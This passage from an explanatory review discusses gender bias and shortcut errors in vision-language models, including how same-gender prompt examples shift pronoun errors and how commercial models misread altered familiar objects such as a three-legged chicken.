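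A small gap doesn't prove that a model is fair either. A model that wrote "his" for every doctor and "her" for every nurse could have a gap of zero if it made as many errors on women as on men. Qwen3-VL's results for one-person pictures could hide little stereotyping of this kind, because the model chose the wrong pronoun for only 2.9% of the men and none of the women.

#### Examples in the prompt

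People often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. Xiang and colleagues tested what happens when all the examples show the same gender. In two-person pictures, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women when given eight examples of men, and for 9.7% when given eight examples of women. In one-person pictures, MiniCPM-o's gap reversed, from 27.5 points against women with no examples to 27.2 points against men with eight examples of women.

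The model was given the same picture each time, so the change must have come from the examples. This is strong evidence that something other than the person's appearance can determine which word the model uses. It isn't evidence about the effect of laptops, since the cue was in the prompt rather than the scene.

The effect on captions was much smaller. Phi-3.5-vision mislabelled 2.25% of the women after eight examples of men and 0.79% after eight examples of women. When the models answered questions about a picture, such as whether the person was sitting or standing, the gender of the examples made almost no difference.

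One-sided examples can also arise by accident. Developers may have a program choose the examples most similar to the new picture, and here the COCO pictures it could choose from showed two men for every woman. With eight examples chosen by the program, Phi-3.5-vision's caption errors were about as lopsided as with examples of men alone. When the program chose from equal numbers of women and men, the gap fell from about 2.3 points to between 1.3 and 1.5. Measures of caption quality did not reveal the gap, as Tang and colleagues had also found.

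### Familiar objects with one detail changed

The captioning tests above cover open models. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested a related fault in five commercial models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a chicken a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" A model that answers "two" because it recognises a chicken is right about every ordinary chicken but wrong about the altered one. This is a shortcut by the definition used for captions, because the model uses the kind of animal as a proxy for the number of legs.

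All five models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the 1,392 altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. On the altered animals, they averaged 2.1%. The optical illusions raised the overall average because they called for a yes or no, and the models got about half of them right. On the other six kinds of picture, the models averaged about 11%.

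Poor counting is unlikely to explain the five models' errors on the altered pictures. Most alterations changed a number by one, so a model that often miscounts by one would frequently give the familiar answer, but it would also make mistakes on the original pictures, and these models made none. They also did badly when they didn't have to count. Asked whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs", or a similar question about another altered object, they were right 25% of the time.

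Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Vo and colleagues infer that the background makes the model more likely to give the familiar answer. For animal photographs, this meant cutting the animal out of its surroundings, so the result resembles the earlier experiments with birds and backgrounds. For flags and game boards, the researchers had to change much of the design itself, which makes the average harder to interpret.

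The errors may not come from the models' image networks. On the leg pictures, a simple classifier that used only the internal features of such networks was right 95% of the time. The features contained the information about the extra leg, but the rest of the model didn't use it. Kirichenko and colleagues had found much the same in networks trained on pictures of birds.

Telling the models to check their answers or rely only on the picture helped slightly, and showing them examples of altered animals did not help. As models reasoned longer, accuracy on part of the test rose to about 40% and then fell. With tools for cropping and enlarging the picture, o4-mini improved by only about two points, partly because it used them for just 30% of the questions.

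People under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the alterations were hard to spot. Even the lowest human score was more than twice the best model's 20%. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36%.

These scores can't be converted into a rate of gender errors. Training data contains many women with laptops but almost no three-legged chickens, so a model has had far more opportunity to learn that a laptop is a poor guide to gender. Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models they tested. Both date from 2025, and their makers have since released several more capable models.
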